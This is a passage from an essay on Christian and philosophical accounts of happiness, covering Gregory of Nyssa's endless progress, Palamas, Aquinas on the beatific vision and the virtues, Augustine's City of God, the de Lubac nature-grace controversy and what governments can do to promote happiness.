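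Gregory of Nyssa, another fourth-century bishop, disagreed more sharply with the idea that desire comes to rest. In *The Life of Moses* he considers why Moses, who had already spoken with God face to face, still asked to see God's glory. He answers that the desire for God is limitless because God is, so those who see God always want to see more of him. Scholars call this endless progress *epektasis*, from Paul's phrase about straining forward to what lies ahead.

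Aquinas thinks that people who are still moving toward a goal have not reached it. Gregory would say that they already have all they can hold, and that each new gift enlarges their capacity for the next. Both accounts begin with an infinite God and a finite mind, which alone give no reason for progress to stop. On Aquinas's theory, God gives the light of glory in different amounts, so God could presumably keep giving more. Aquinas rules this out because he thinks charity stops growing once people reach their goal, and because he defines perfect happiness as leaving nothing to desire. Someone who does not share that definition has good reason to prefer Gregory's account.

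### Essence and energies

In the fourteenth century, monks on Mount Athos in Greece said that while praying they saw the same light the apostles had seen shining from Christ at the Transfiguration. Gregory Palamas, a monk who later became archbishop of Thessalonica, defended them by distinguishing God's essence from his energies, meaning his activities. He held that no creature will ever know the essence, even in heaven, but that the energies are uncreated and are truly God, so people who share in them share in God himself. He also thought that grace could transform the body's eyes so that they perceived this light, which Aquinas denied.

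Councils in Constantinople endorsed Palamas from 1341 onward, a few years after Benedict XII declared that the saints see God's essence. Both traditions had to explain the same early texts. John Chrysostom, for example, said that even the angels have not seen what God is. Aquinas took him to mean that the angels do not comprehend God, while Palamas could read him literally.

A follower of Aquinas will ask how God can be perfectly simple if his essence and energies differ, and whether someone who never sees the essence has really seen God. A follower of Palamas can reply that the sun's warmth really reaches us, although we could not survive on its surface. The comparison shows how someone can receive something real without receiving everything, but it does not answer the question about simplicity, because the sun has parts.

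### Protestant accounts of enjoying God

Many Protestants have preferred to speak of enjoying God. The *Westminster Shorter Catechism* of 1647 opens by saying that our chief end is to glorify God and to enjoy him forever, which recalls Augustine more than Aquinas. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century pastor in New England, called heaven "a world of love" and thought that the happiness of the saints would increase forever, a view closer to Gregory of Nyssa's.

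The Anglican theologian Hans Boersma objects that Aquinas directs attention to the divine essence when Christians should expect to see God in and through Christ for eternity. He also suggests that the blessed may see God partly with their physical eyes, which would explain why the resurrection makes them happier. Vial replies that an eye able to see God would no longer be an eye, whereas grace is supposed to perfect what we are. She points out that Aquinas expects the saints to see Christ's risen body, one another and the new creation with their eyes. This answers the complaint that he had no use for eyes in heaven, but it does not fully answer the one about Christ, since Aquinas still makes the vision of the essence the heart of happiness.

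### Does the vision leave human nature behind?

Van Dyke argues that Aquinas's heaven transcends human nature more than it fulfills it. She finds his account consistent but thinks it gives up too much, especially for readers who admire his insistence that a human being is one thing made of body and soul. She traces the problem to his view that perfect happiness satisfies every natural desire, so that any change would be a loss.

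As a result, nobody in heaven reasons from one thought to the next or becomes a better person, and there are no dangers to face with courage. People have glorified bodies, which Aquinas says will be bright, agile and immune to harm, and which Van Dyke compares to those of the vampires in the *Twilight* novels. But these bodies take no part in the activity that makes people happy, and she calls them "glorious hood ornaments". In another comparison, the body is a ladder that we climb to reach happiness and then plate with gold rather than use again.

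Joseph Trabbic defended Aquinas by saying that a healthy body helps the intellect work well. Van Dyke answers that in heaven the body helps only by not getting in the way, which hardly counts as help. Vial's account of glorified senses offers a better defense. She argues that the blessed can know creation through their senses while they see God, just as someone can reach the same conclusion by two arguments. Van Dyke considers a similar idea and replies that, according to the *Summa contra Gentiles*, the blessed already know individual things by seeing God, so their senses could add only a much fainter version of that knowledge.

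Aquinas's remark about curiosity in the *Summa Theologiae* allows the senses a slightly larger role. If seeing God does not reveal to the blessed everything that other people think and do, they could still learn some of it by looking and listening. The body would then be useful in heaven, though still not for seeing God, the activity that matters most.

The end of moral struggle seems a smaller loss. Firefighters do not want fires to continue so that they can keep being brave. Losing the chance to be generous seems worse, because people can enjoy giving for its own sake. Aquinas said that on earth a happy person needs friends to do them good, but friends who lack nothing need little help. They can still enjoy one another's company, though that is only part of what friends do now.

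Aquinas might accept the word "transcends", since he says that the vision of God exceeds the natural power of every creature. He would deny that it leaves human nature behind, because the intellect still understands and the will still loves. This is a good reply for the intellect and the will, but the body seems to be glorified without being given anything to do.

### Would it be tedious?

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that endless life would be unbearable. The title comes from a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three hundred years. She no longer finds joy in anything and refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thinks this was bound to happen. Some desires, such as wanting to finish a book or raise a child, give us a reason to go on living. If a person's character stays the same, sooner or later everything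 that could matter to her will have happened. If her character keeps changing, the distant future person may not be her, or may care about nothing that she cares about now.

In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas argues that the blessed never grow tired of God. Nothing we look at with wonder can be tedious, he says, and the blessed always wonder at God because they never comprehend him. He also thinks that they see God in a single unending act rather than a series of experiences. Elina was bored because she had heard the same songs and met the same sort of people too many times, but a single act involves no such repetition.

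Williams anticipated something like this. He doubted that any activity could be absorbing at every moment, and he thought that people who lost themselves in one forever would no longer have a reason to care that they were the ones who survived. Aquinas can answer that the blessed do not lose themselves, because union in understanding leaves two distinct beings, and love requires both. Williams's doubt that anything could always be absorbing is harder to answer. Everything that absorbs us on earth is finite, so we can infer little from our experience of boredom about how we would respond to an infinite good, and we cannot rule out that we would tire of one.

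Other replies do not depend on God. John Martin Fischer argues in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that only some pleasures wear out. People keep enjoying good meals and music if they come at reasonable intervals, and he counts prayer and meditation among the repeatable pleasures too. This makes Elina's boredom look less inevitable, though enjoying such pleasures for a few decades is weak evidence that we could enjoy them for eternity.

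The best reply to Williams is that the vision is one unchanging act, so nobody can grow bored with it. But this strengthens Van Dyke's objection, because nobody can learn or grow in an unchanging act. Gregory of Nyssa's account allows growth, and because it is growth in one lasting love, the person at any later stage still cares about what she cared about before. But this growth takes time, so to rule out boredom Gregory has to rely on God always having something new to show her.

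## Happiness in this life and the limits of promoting it

Augustine and Aquinas agreed that nobody is perfectly happy on earth, because nobody here sees God's essence. They differed over how much happiness people can have in this life.

### Augustine against the philosophers

Augustine begins Book XIX of the *City of God* by counting the possible theories of happiness. The Roman scholar Varro had calculated that there could be 288 schools of philosophy. Varro thought people naturally want pleasure, repose, both together, or a wider set of natural goods such as health and intelligence. They can rank any of these four above virtue, below it or level with it, which makes twelve positions. Varro doubled the number because philosophers may or may not also seek their friends' good, doubled it again because they may hold their views as certain or only probable, and doubled it a third time because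 they may or may not live like Cynics. He then tripled it because they may prefer leisure, business or a mixture. He discarded these later distinctions because they do not concern what happiness is, and chose the view that people should seek both virtue and the natural goods for their own sake.

Augustine thinks philosophers who look for complete happiness in this life are bound to fail. Even a wise man can go blind or deaf, be bent by a curved spine until he walks on all fours, or lose his reason to a fever. Virtue is more secure, but Augustine treats it as further evidence that this life is troubled. People use temperance to fight bad desires, prudence to watch for mistakes, and courage to bear evils patiently, and they would not need these virtues in this form if all were well. He says that someone still engaged in this struggle has not yet reached the happiness he seeks.

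An Aristotelian would object that truly temperate people don't have to fight their desires, because they enjoy acting well. Augustine doubts that anyone on earth is wise enough to be free of that fight. He may be right about most people, but a man who gave up alcohol thirty years ago may no longer want any.

Augustine is hardest on the Stoics, who said that a wise man is always happy, even when blind and in pain, but also that he may kill himself if his sufferings become too great. Augustine asks why anyone would flee a happy life. This argument is good against the Stoics but works less well against Aristotle's followers, who can say that the life was happy until the suffering came. Augustine answers that a life that is not secure cannot be happy. Much of his case depends on this premise, and an Aristotelian can reject it because something can be good without lasting forever.

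Augustine agrees with the philosophers that a happy life is social, but he thinks social life also brings sorrows. Secret enemies may live in one's household. A man can communicate better with his dog than with a foreigner whose language he does not know. Even a just war gives a wise man reason to grieve. True friends are our greatest comfort, yet the more of them we have, the more we fear for them, and we fear their betrayal even more than their death. We could avoid this grief only by giving up affection, which he considers inhuman.

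Augustine's most disturbing example is a judge. Roman judges could not see into anyone's conscience, so they tortured witnesses and defendants to find the truth. An innocent man might confess to stop the pain and be executed, and the judge still would not know whether the man had been guilty. Augustine says a wise man will serve as a judge anyway, because society needs judges. He does not think such a judge acts from malice, but he denies that the judge is happy.

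Augustine allows that people who live in hope of heaven are happy already, though more in hope than in reality. He calls earthly happiness without that hope "a false happiness and profound misery". He even says that virtues practiced without reference to God are really vices, because pride corrupts them. This is hard to believe of an unbeliever who sits up all night with a sick neighbor and never thinks of taking credit.

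### A real share in happiness

Aquinas cites this book of the *City of God* and accepts most of its evidence. In *The Attainment of Beatitude*, the last question in his treatment of happiness, he sorts the evils of life into ignorance in the mind, disorder in the desires and affliction in the body. He adds that people want to keep the goods they have, but death takes them all away. Yet he concludes, more mildly than Augustine, that people can have "a sort of participation in beatitude" on earth. Those who call this life happy are not completely mistaken, because this partial happiness resembles true happiness. People can reach it by their natural powers, just as they can acquire virtue.

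Stenberg describes the person Aquinas has in mind as ordinary but enviable. She has food, clothing, reasonably good health, and friends with whom she eats, thinks and works. She enjoys much of what she does. She knows that her happiness is fragile, and she values it neither too much nor too little. Aquinas says she needs health and possessions because earthly happiness consists in virtuous activity, which illness or poverty can prevent. How much a person needs therefore depends on what she does, and a hermit can manage with less than a hospital director.

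According to Aquinas, people can lose the happiness of contemplation when illness destroys their knowledge, or when other business takes up all their attention. They lose the happiness of an active life if they turn from virtue to vice. Misfortune can damage this happiness by preventing many good actions, but it cannot destroy it, because a person who bears misfortune well still acts virtuously. On this view, a nurse who loses her job and savings is less happy, but not simply unhappy. Dementia is a harder case because it can take away the ability to bear misfortune well, and with it the happiness of an active life.

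Aquinas also argues that perfect happiness must be secure. Origen, a third-century theologian, had taught that souls could fall back into misery after reaching heaven. Aquinas replies that happy people want to keep their happiness. If they fear losing it, or know that they will, they are troubled. If they wrongly believe they cannot lose it, they are in error, which is bad for the mind. So they are perfectly happy only if they cannot lose their happiness and know that they cannot.

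The same argument explains why Aquinas calls earthly happiness imperfect. The argument applies even to a contented woman who never thinks about death. She is neither afraid nor mistaken, but her peace depends on not thinking about something true.

### What "imperfect" means

Imperfect happiness could be a lesser kind of happiness, an early stage of the perfect kind, or something that only resembles it. Aquinas says things that support all three readings.

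Aquinas says that earthly happiness and the vision of God are different kinds of activity, because an activity's kind is determined by its object. If so, earthly happiness could not become heavenly happiness just by increasing. But he also says that the contemplation of truth begins in this life and is completed in the next, whereas active and civic life end with this one. The French Jesuit Henri de Lubac points to this continuity in *Duplex Hominis Beatitudo* (2008, first published in 1948). The two claims are compatible. A girl who exchanges letters with a father she has never met has begun to know him, even though reading his letters is a different kind of act from meeting him.

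Aquinas also calls earthly happiness a likeness of the perfect kind, without explaining how the two are alike. Many scholars think the two kinds share an object. Stenberg counts the philosopher Denis Bradley among several who hold that people are happy on earth when they contemplate God in some way. Some of these scholars add that anyone who contemplates eternal truth is contemplating God, even without realizing it. Stenberg objects that this view excludes people who lead active lives, although Aquinas says they can be happy, and includes vicious scholars who think about eternal truths, although Aquinas says vicious people cannot be happy.

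The theologian Jean Porter thinks the likeness lies in how far people have developed their powers. Her view makes room for active lives, but Stenberg challenges it by comparing two men. One is a superb athlete and a brilliant scholar, but vicious. The other is neither strong nor clever, but he takes good care of his ailing parents. The first man seems to have developed more of his powers, yet Aquinas would call only the second happy. A healthy fox has also developed its powers, but Aquinas denies that animals can be happy. Porter could reply that only the development of a rational nature counts, but Stenberg thinks she would then need to explain why.

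On Stenberg's hybrid reading, happiness in heaven and happiness on earth are alike because in both a person enjoys a good activity. In heaven that activity is knowing God, while on earth many activities qualify. This reading fits Aquinas's judgments about particular people better than the other two do, but it has some trouble explaining his claim that people who bear adversity well keep some of their happiness. Someone may bear constant pain well but enjoy very little. Stenberg could reply that such a person still takes some satisfaction in acting well, which is often true, though it isn't obvious that it always is.

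Bradley stresses the gap between earthly happiness and what people want. He calls the human condition "natural endlessness", a phrase Van Dyke quotes, by which he means that our final end is one "which nature demands but cannot provide".

### If people want God by nature, how can God be a gift?

The word "demands" raises a problem that has divided Catholic theologians for centuries. Aquinas says that people naturally desire to see God, and that natural desires are not in vain. He also says that seeing God is a gift of grace, which God owes to nobody. But if God gave people a desire that only he can satisfy, and that desire cannot be in vain, he seems to owe them the gift.

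*A New Approach to the Natural Desire to See God* divides theologians by whether they think human nature is directed to the vision of God. Those who deny this must explain how the vision fulfills our nature, while those who affirm it must explain how grace differs from nature.

In Healy (2008), *Henri de Lubac on Nature and Grace*, the dispute begins with Denys the Carthusian (d. 1471), a monk who argued against Aquinas that natural desire cannot reach further than natural ability. A generation later Cajetan, a Dominican cardinal, accepted this principle but did not want to contradict Aquinas, so he said that Aquinas was describing the desires of people whom grace had already raised. Later theologians supported the principle with Aristotle's remark that if nature had inclined the heavenly bodies to move in straight lines, it would also have given them the means to do so.

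These theologians developed the idea of "pure nature". They held that God could have created human beings without offering them the vision, and that people would then have had a lesser happiness suited to their powers. In their view, human nature has only an "obediential potency" for the vision, meaning that God can raise it that high if he chooses. This keeps the gift free, but it can make the gift seem unnecessary. Healy quotes an early twentieth-century *Catholic Encyclopedia* article which claims that people are naturally entitled to a knowledge of God that "really satisfies the heart", and he asks why anyone who could have that would bother with anything better.

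De Lubac attacked the whole system in *Surnaturel* (1946). The dispute that followed has been called the "most bitter controversy within twentieth-century Thomism" (quoted in Himes, *Lonergan's Position on the Natural Desire to See God*).

Part of de Lubac's case was historical. Aquinas says there are two kinds of human happiness, natural and supernatural. Suárez took the natural kind to be what people would have enjoyed in a world without grace. In his 1948 article, de Lubac goes through Aquinas's works from first to last and finds that natural happiness is always happiness "in this life", the kind Aristotle described.

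He is convincing about the passages he quotes, but they do not settle everything. He mentions in a footnote that a group of commentators at Salamanca read Aquinas as allowing some natural happiness to souls separated from their bodies. Aquinas thought that unbaptized infants were at peace without the vision of God, and they seem to have this sort of happiness. Bradley, who sympathizes with the historians, grants in a 2012 review of *The Natural Desire to See God* that Aquinas thought God could have created people in a purely natural state, though Aquinas did not make much of the possibility.

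De Lubac also rejected the principle behind pure nature. He held that God built a desire for himself into human nature, before any gift of grace, and that people on their own can neither satisfy this desire nor know exactly what would satisfy it. He denied that the desire gives them a claim on God. Healy compares it to wanting someone's friendship, which nobody can demand, because a friendship given on demand would not be what we wanted.

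Aquinas offers some support for this. He says that although human beings cannot reach happiness alone, nature did not fail them, because it gave them free choice, by which they can turn to God for help. He quotes Aristotle's remark that what we can do through our friends we can in a sense do ourselves. He also says that a patient who can recover completely with medicine is better off than one who can recover only partly without it.

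The book Bradley reviewed, by the American theologian Lawrence Feingold, defends the older view. Feingold thinks de Lubac cannot explain why God would not owe the vision to creatures whose nature he had directed to it. In his account, people begin to want to see God when they learn that the world has a cause and wonder what it is. He says this desire does not show what human nature is for, because only grace directs people to the vision. A writer for VoegelinView objects that this makes the longing for God too much like curiosity about the causes of the American Civil War, which someone could leave unsatisfied without being any less human. Feingold can answer that the cause of everything matters more than the causes of a war, but he still has to explain why it matters so much to us in particular.

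Bradley raises a difficulty about obediential potency. He counts 19 places where Aquinas uses the term or a close variant. Nine of them concern miracles, such as changing water into wine, and Aquinas never explicitly applies the term to the vision of God. Water has no longing to become wine, so the comparison seems to leave out the desire that started the argument. Feingold adds that the human potency is special because it is rooted in our spiritual nature. Bradley replies that this brings back the original problem, because human nature, and not only God's power, then explains why people can receive the vision.

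In 1950 Pope Pius XII rejected the view that God could not create intelligent beings without calling them to the vision of God. Both sides accepted this but understood it differently. Feingold and his allies think that God could have made us exactly as we are without calling us to it. De Lubac thought that God could have made intelligent creatures without this call, but that their nature would have differed from ours.

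De Lubac is right that wanting a gift does not create a right to it. But God, unlike most givers, also created the desire. If a mother taught her son to love music and then locked the piano for good, she would break no contract, yet we would think less of her. De Lubac can answer that God gave people the desire because he already intended to offer them its fulfillment, so that both come from his generosity. This answers the worry about debt, but it commits de Lubac to saying that people to whom God had never made the offer would have had a different nature, even if they thought and behaved just as we do.

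### What governments can and cannot supply

Both sides hold that only the vision of God satisfies people completely, so neither thinks a government could make anyone completely happy. In a work on kingship that de Lubac quotes, Aquinas says the cares of earthly life would be enough for people if they had no end beyond themselves.

If earthly happiness consists in virtuous activity, a government can still do much to promote it by providing the conditions for that activity. It can run clinics and schools, keep the peace, enforce contracts and make sure that people have enough to eat. It can also limit working hours so that people have time for their friends.

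Happiness, for Aquinas, is an activity, and a state cannot perform it for its citizens. A town can open a library, but its residents have to do the reading. Similarly, a court can make a man repay his debts without making him honest. The encyclopedia entry *Aquinas, Thomas* explains that, for Aquinas, law cannot aim at complete virtue and reaches private thoughts only where they affect public order. He thinks law aims at friendship among citizens, but justice can only remove obstacles to it. Perfect peace requires charity, which comes from God. The entry also records that Aquinas thought heresy could deserve the death penalty, even though he believed the state could not make people holy. An argument for religious freedom based on his theory must therefore go beyond what he said.

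Augustine gives a better account of how people who disagree about the complete good can live together. Members of the earthly and heavenly cities have different final aims, but both need food, safety and some agreement about the law. He says Christians should obey the laws that secure these things and accept differences of custom, as long as nobody prevents them from worshiping God. They should also pray for Babylon, his name for the earthly city, because they share its peace. A Christian and an atheist can therefore support the same clinic without agreeing about what health is ultimately for.

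De Lubac and his opponents draw different political lessons from their dispute. Healy reports that de Lubac blamed the theory of pure nature for opening the way to secularism. If human nature had a satisfying end of its own, a society could pursue that end and treat God as optional. Steven Long, who defends pure nature, also rejects a politics that leaves God out. In Bradley's summary, Long thinks secular politics needs a natural law that depends on God, not just a practical agreement about rights. Both positions would make cooperation harder than it was for Augustine, who asked only for a shared peace.

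A government can use surveys to find out whether its policies help. If the average answer on the Cantril ladder rises from 6 to 7, people probably like their lives better. The government can fairly report that, but it should not claim to have brought them seven-tenths of the way to complete happiness, because people can be wrong about what belongs at the top of the ladder. The same caution applies to schools, charities and companies, including any that test how well their AI systems help people flourish.

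Presenting a partial good as complete does harm even when the good is real. A man who mistakes a painkiller for a cure feels better, but he may stop looking for treatment. Augustine's "false happiness" is similar, in that people who believe comfort and security are all there is to want may stop asking whether they want anything else. Presenting a partial good as complete is also cruel to those who cannot have it. If a health ministry taught that health was happiness, people with incurable illnesses would have to conclude that they could never be happy.

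A government that could supply everything that matters would also be politically dangerous, because its citizens would have little reason to refuse it anything. On Aquinas's theory they do have a reason, since no ruler can give them everything they need. An atheist can accept most of this argument, because someone who thinks there is no complete good has just as much reason to distrust a government that promises one.

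### Does hope of heaven devalue earthly improvement?

Critics say that people who expect perfect happiness after death have little reason to improve life before it. Augustine gives them some evidence, because he saw the evil in judicial torture and slavery but did not call for people to abolish either. He described the cruelty of torture clearly, yet the wise judge he imagined went on using it because he thought the courts needed it. Many countries later abolished judicial torture and kept their courts. Augustine also said that slavery came from sin and that nobody is a slave by nature, but he advised slaves whose masters would not free them to serve willingly until all injustice passes away.

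This resignation does not follow from hope of heaven. A doctor has good reason to treat her patients even though they will all die eventually. Augustine says that earthly peace is not to be despised, that love of neighbor means injuring nobody and doing good to everyone within reach, and that nobody may become so absorbed in contemplation that he forgets what he owes his neighbor. Aquinas has a further reason to value earthly improvement, since he thinks earthly happiness is a real share in perfect happiness. On his view, helping a neighbor recover from an illness may restore part of that neighbor's happiness.

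A more serious worry is that people who believe in an eternal good may sacrifice other people's earthly goods to it. Augustine says he would rather hear that his friends had died than that they had lost their faith. A man can feel this and still treat his friends kindly. But Augustine also supported penalties against the Donatists, partly for the good of their souls. His rule against injuring anyone did not stop him, because he thought correcting people in this way was a kindness.

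## Virtue and charity as parts of a good life

Augustine believed he was being kind to the Donatists, but kind intentions do not guarantee good actions. Aquinas thought that acting well also takes virtues, and that happiness on earth consists largely in exercising them. He calls a virtue a habit, meaning a stable disposition that lets a person act well readily and with pleasure. A just man keeps this disposition even while he sleeps and uses it by choice, rather than following a routine without thinking.

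In *Quaestiones Disputatae de Virtutibus*, which Ralph McInerny translated in 1999, Aquinas explains why people need such habits. Fire can only heat, so it needs no training, but a person who tells the truth on Monday may lie on Tuesday. A virtue makes good action steady and prompt. An honest woman who gets too much change does not have to work out whether to give it back, though the habit does not force her to return it. Virtue also makes good action pleasant, because a habit becomes a kind of second nature and people enjoy what suits their nature.

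Augustine defined virtue as a good quality of mind by which we live rightly, which nobody uses badly, and which God "works in us without us". Aquinas accepts the definition but says that the last clause fits only some virtues. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, he defends the claim that nobody uses virtue badly against the objection that people can be proud of their honesty. He replies that a proud man is admiring his honesty, not acting from it.

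### Acquired and infused virtues

Theologians call four virtues "cardinal", from the Latin for "hinge". Prudence is good judgment about what to do, justice is a steady will to give others their due, courage is firmness in the face of fear, and temperance is moderation in food, drink and sex. The Catholic Treasury Network, summarizing question 61 of this part of the *Summa*, explains that these are distinct habits rather than phases of one master virtue.

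Aquinas nevertheless thinks that nobody can have one virtue completely without the others. In New Advent's *Question 65. The connection of virtues*, he describes a man who has learned to control his anger but not his lust. Aquinas does not call this useful habit a virtue, because the man's desires still distort his judgment, so he lacks prudence. But many brave soldiers drink too much, and it seems wrong to deny that they are brave. Aquinas can say that they have imperfect courage, meaning an inclination to do brave things.

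People acquire moral virtues by practice, much as they learn an instrument. But Aquinas thinks practice prepares them only for the happiness within their natural powers. For perfect beatitude they need virtues that God gives them, which he calls infused. Three of these are the theological virtues, so called partly because God is their object. According to *The Theological Virtues*, question 62 in the same part, faith lets a person accept what reason could not discover, hope lets her look forward to a happiness she can reach with God's help, and charity unites her to God. Aquinas says she shares in God's nature as burning wood shares in the nature of fire, although wood is not fire.

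Aquinas also thinks that God infuses moral virtues, including a second kind of temperance. Faith, hope and charity direct people to God, but he argues in New Advent's *Question 63. The cause of virtues* that people need the infused moral virtues to handle everything else in relation to God.

| | How a person gets them | What they concern | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acquired moral virtues** | By practice | Food, money, danger, other people | Human reason |
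| **Infused moral virtues** | From God, along with charity | The same things, in relation to God | God's law |
| **Theological virtues** | From God | God | God |

Aquinas illustrates the difference between acquired and infused temperance with food. A man with acquired temperance follows reason and eats in a way that neither harms his health nor clouds his mind. Infused temperance follows God's law, which means he should sometimes eat less than that, as Paul did when he chastised his body to bring it under control. Because the two moderate the desire for food for different reasons, Aquinas concludes that they are different virtues. He does not think infused temperance overrides reason altogether, since he says nobody should fast so severely that they cannot do their duty.

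A Stoic might also fast to master his appetites, so fasting alone does not show that someone has infused temperance. Aquinas would also distinguish the Stoic from the Christian by what each is preparing for. Aristotle had said that citizens need different virtues under different forms of government, and Aquinas thinks that infused virtues fit people to be "fellow-citizens with the saints". His argument therefore depends on the existence of a city of saints.

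Infused virtue raises another problem. Aquinas believes that when a heavy drinker repents, God gives him temperance together with charity, yet the drinker may still crave a drink every evening. He seems to have a virtue that makes acting well neither easy nor pleasant. Aquinas says traces of the drinker's earlier acts get in the way, just as a scholar who is sleepy or unwell finds it hard to think. Acquired virtue does not have this problem, because the practice that builds it also wears away the opposite habits. Sherwin, in *Infused Virtue and the Effects of Acquired Vice*, takes the lasting effects of vice as a test case for the whole theory.

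The drinker probably needs both acquired and infused temperance. Mirkes (1998), in *Aquinas on the Unity of Perfect Moral Virtue*, finds that Aquinas thought a Christian could have acquired and infused moral virtues together, but wrote much less about the infused ones. On this view, grace gives the man a new reason to stay sober, and months of practice make sobriety easier. An observer who saw only the practice could explain his recovery without mentioning grace, so the case gives an unbeliever little reason to accept infused virtue.

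### Charity as friendship with God

Aquinas defines charity as a friendship between human beings and God. Aristotle had thought the gods too far above us for friendship, and *Treatise on Charity*, a set of course notes from Notre Dame, lists this inequality among the objections Aquinas must answer. He answers it using Aristotle's own account of what friendship requires.

Friends want good things for each other. A man who loves wine wants it for himself, and Aquinas says it would be absurd to call him a friend of the wine. Goodwill between friends must be mutual, and it must be based on something they share, as relatives share a family and fellow travelers share a road. Aquinas's Latin word for this in *Charity, Considered in Itself* is *communicatio*. Translators often write "communication", which suggests conversation, but Aquinas means sharing. God shares his own happiness with people,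 and charity is the friendship based on this shared good.

Goodwill is only the beginning of friendship. People watching a boxing match, for example, may suddenly want one boxer to win without otherwise caring about him. *Of The Principal Act Of Charity, Which Is To Love* repeats Aristotle's list of what friends do, which includes enjoying each other's company, choosing the same things, and sharing joys and griefs.

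God lacks nothing, so it is hard to see what good anyone could want for him. Someone who loves God can still be glad of the good God has, as we are glad that a friend is in good health, and can want other people to love God too. *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* (2024) points out that Aquinas never describes this friendship in detail, and argues that it involves mutual love, goodwill and sharing by analogy with human friendship. Aquinas needs this qualification because human friends can usually do something for each other.

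Peter Lombard, whose *Sentences* was the standard theology textbook in Aquinas's time, said that charity is the Holy Spirit himself living in the mind. Lombard meant to honor charity, but Aquinas thought this view diminished it. If the Spirit simply moved a woman to love, as a hand moves a stone, the love would not be her own voluntary act, and so would not be love. Aquinas concludes that charity must be a disposition in her, although God puts it there. He adds that people exercise no other virtue with so much pleasure.

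Charity directs the other virtues because its object is the last end. Aquinas compares it to the art of war, which governs horsemanship. A cavalryman needs riding skill to stay in the saddle, but his commander decides where the cavalry should go. In the same way, a woman who repays a debt acts from justice, and if she has charity she also acts out of love for God. Aquinas calls charity the "form" of the virtues because he thinks the end for which a person acts largely determines what kind of act it is. Justice remains a distinct virtue, since she still has to pay the right amount.

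### The order of charity

Augustine named four things to love, which the Catholic Treasury Network lists as God, ourselves, our neighbor and our body. Aquinas ranks them by how each relates to the happiness shared in charity. God comes first as its source. A person comes next because she shares in it herself, then her neighbor, who is her partner in it. Her body comes last because happiness only overflows into it from the soul.

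When Aquinas puts oneself before one's neighbor, he means only that nobody should damage their own soul for someone else's benefit. So a woman may give her brother a kidney but may not commit perjury to keep him out of prison. Aquinas says that people who accept bodily harm for a friend love themselves more by doing so, because they gain in virtue. Like Augustine, he ranks a neighbor above one's own body, but he does not think everyone must risk their life for a neighbor's safety.

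Aquinas improves on Augustine's claim that we should love everyone equally and help those whom chance has brought close. He agrees that we should want eternal happiness for everyone. But he calls it unreasonable to say that a mother should help her child more than a stranger without feeling more for the child, because our feelings ought to match what we ought to do. He also recognizes that different ties matter in different situations. We invite relatives to a wedding, and a soldier in battle obeys his officer before his father.

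Aquinas's order of charity includes at least one plain mistake. He says that, strictly speaking, we should love our fathers more than our mothers, because he believed that the father is the active cause of a child and the mother supplies only the matter. His biology was wrong, so this argument fails, but the rest of the ranking does not depend on it.

Charity extends to enemies, although they do not return it. Aquinas says that a man who loves his friend will also love the friend's children, even if they hurt or hate him. In the same way, people who love God can love their enemies because their enemies belong to God. This explains how someone could begin to love an enemy, but it may seem to imply that the enemy matters only because of God. Aquinas answers that a person with charity wants the enemy to have eternal happiness, which would be good for the enemy.

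### The Beatitudes as the beginning of happiness

Aquinas thinks that acting virtuously on earth is already part of being happy, just as playing well is part of what a girl practices the piano for. If virtue were only a means to happiness, God could reward it with something unrelated, as a father might pay his daughter to practice.

Aquinas's best illustration is the Beatitudes, the sayings that open Jesus's Sermon on the Mount, such as "Blessed are the merciful". In *Of The Beatitudes*, question 69 of the same part, Aquinas says they describe acts, not dispositions. He attributes these acts to the virtues and above all to the gifts of the Holy Spirit, which make people responsive to God's guidance.

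Aquinas arranges the Beatitudes around three common ideas of happiness: a life of pleasure, an active life and a life of contemplation. He thinks the poor in spirit, the meek and those who mourn have given up the mistake of looking for happiness in pleasure. He assigns mercy and the hunger for justice to the active life. Cleanness of heart and peacemaking are, for him, effects of the active life that prepare people for contemplation. He places contemplation itself among their rewards, because Jesus promises the clean of heart that they will see God.

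Theologians disagreed about whether people receive the rewards Jesus promised in this life or after death. Ambrose thought after death, Augustine thought in this life, and John Chrysostom thought some of each. Aquinas says that all the rewards begin in this life and become complete in the next. He compares good actions to a tree's leaves, which let us hope for fruit. We hope differently once the first fruit appears, as it has in people who have made great progress. They already have some of the promised comfort, mercy and understanding.

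Virtue is part of earthly happiness and prepares people for perfect happiness. It is harder to call virtue part of perfect happiness itself, which Aquinas places in seeing God. Those who see God no longer need faith, and they no longer need hope because they have what they hoped for. Charity, which is friendship with God, begins in this life and becomes complete in heaven, so it connects the two kinds of happiness more directly than any other virtue does.

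Aquinas also says that good people never lack spiritual rewards in this life, even when they receive no material ones. Many good people would deny that they have such rewards. Aquinas could say that an exhausted nurse's patience is itself a reward, whether or not she notices it. But he also thinks that delight always accompanies happiness, so a reward she never enjoys could be only a small beginning of happiness.

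### Is love of others self-serving?

Aquinas says that people want everything for the sake of their own complete good. If so, a woman who visits a sick neighbor seems to do it ultimately for her own sake, and charity looks like a means of getting into heaven.

Duns Scotus avoided this conclusion by arguing that the will has two basic inclinations, an idea he took from Anselm of Canterbury. The affection for advantage inclines people to seek their own happiness, and the affection for justice inclines them to love things for their intrinsic worth. Scotus imagines an angel with only the affection for advantage. It would want its own happiness as much as possible, and nobody could blame it for this, any more than we blame a wolf for hunting. He thinks people are free because the affection for justice allows them to restrain their desire for their own good.

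Anders Nygren, a Swedish Lutheran theologian, objected more broadly in *Agape and Eros*, published in the 1930s. He contrasted *eros*, a desire for whatever will fulfill the lover, with *agape*, God's love for people who have done nothing to deserve it. He thought Augustine had blended the two and that medieval theology inherited the blend. But Nygren's standard suits God better than human beings. People who love God receive something from him, and Nygren himself thought "faith" a better word than "love" for their response. Human friendship would also be rather cold if neither friend hoped to enjoy the other's company.

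Thomists reply that to love is to want a good for someone. When the woman takes soup to her neighbor, she wants the soup for the neighbor's sake. Aquinas would say that she loves the soup with the "love of concupiscence" and the neighbor with the "love of friendship". Loving people in this way is part of her own happiness, and she would miss that part if she visited only to become happy.

Aquinas applies the same distinction to God. One objection in the *Summa* is that people love God only as much as they love enjoying him. Aquinas answers that wanting to enjoy God is the love of concupiscence, and that people with charity have a greater love of friendship for him, because God's goodness is greater than their share in it. He also argues that a part naturally loves the good of the whole more than its own, as citizens accept losses for their city. This comparison is less helpful because, unlike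 a hand, a citizen has a life apart from the whole that she can lose.

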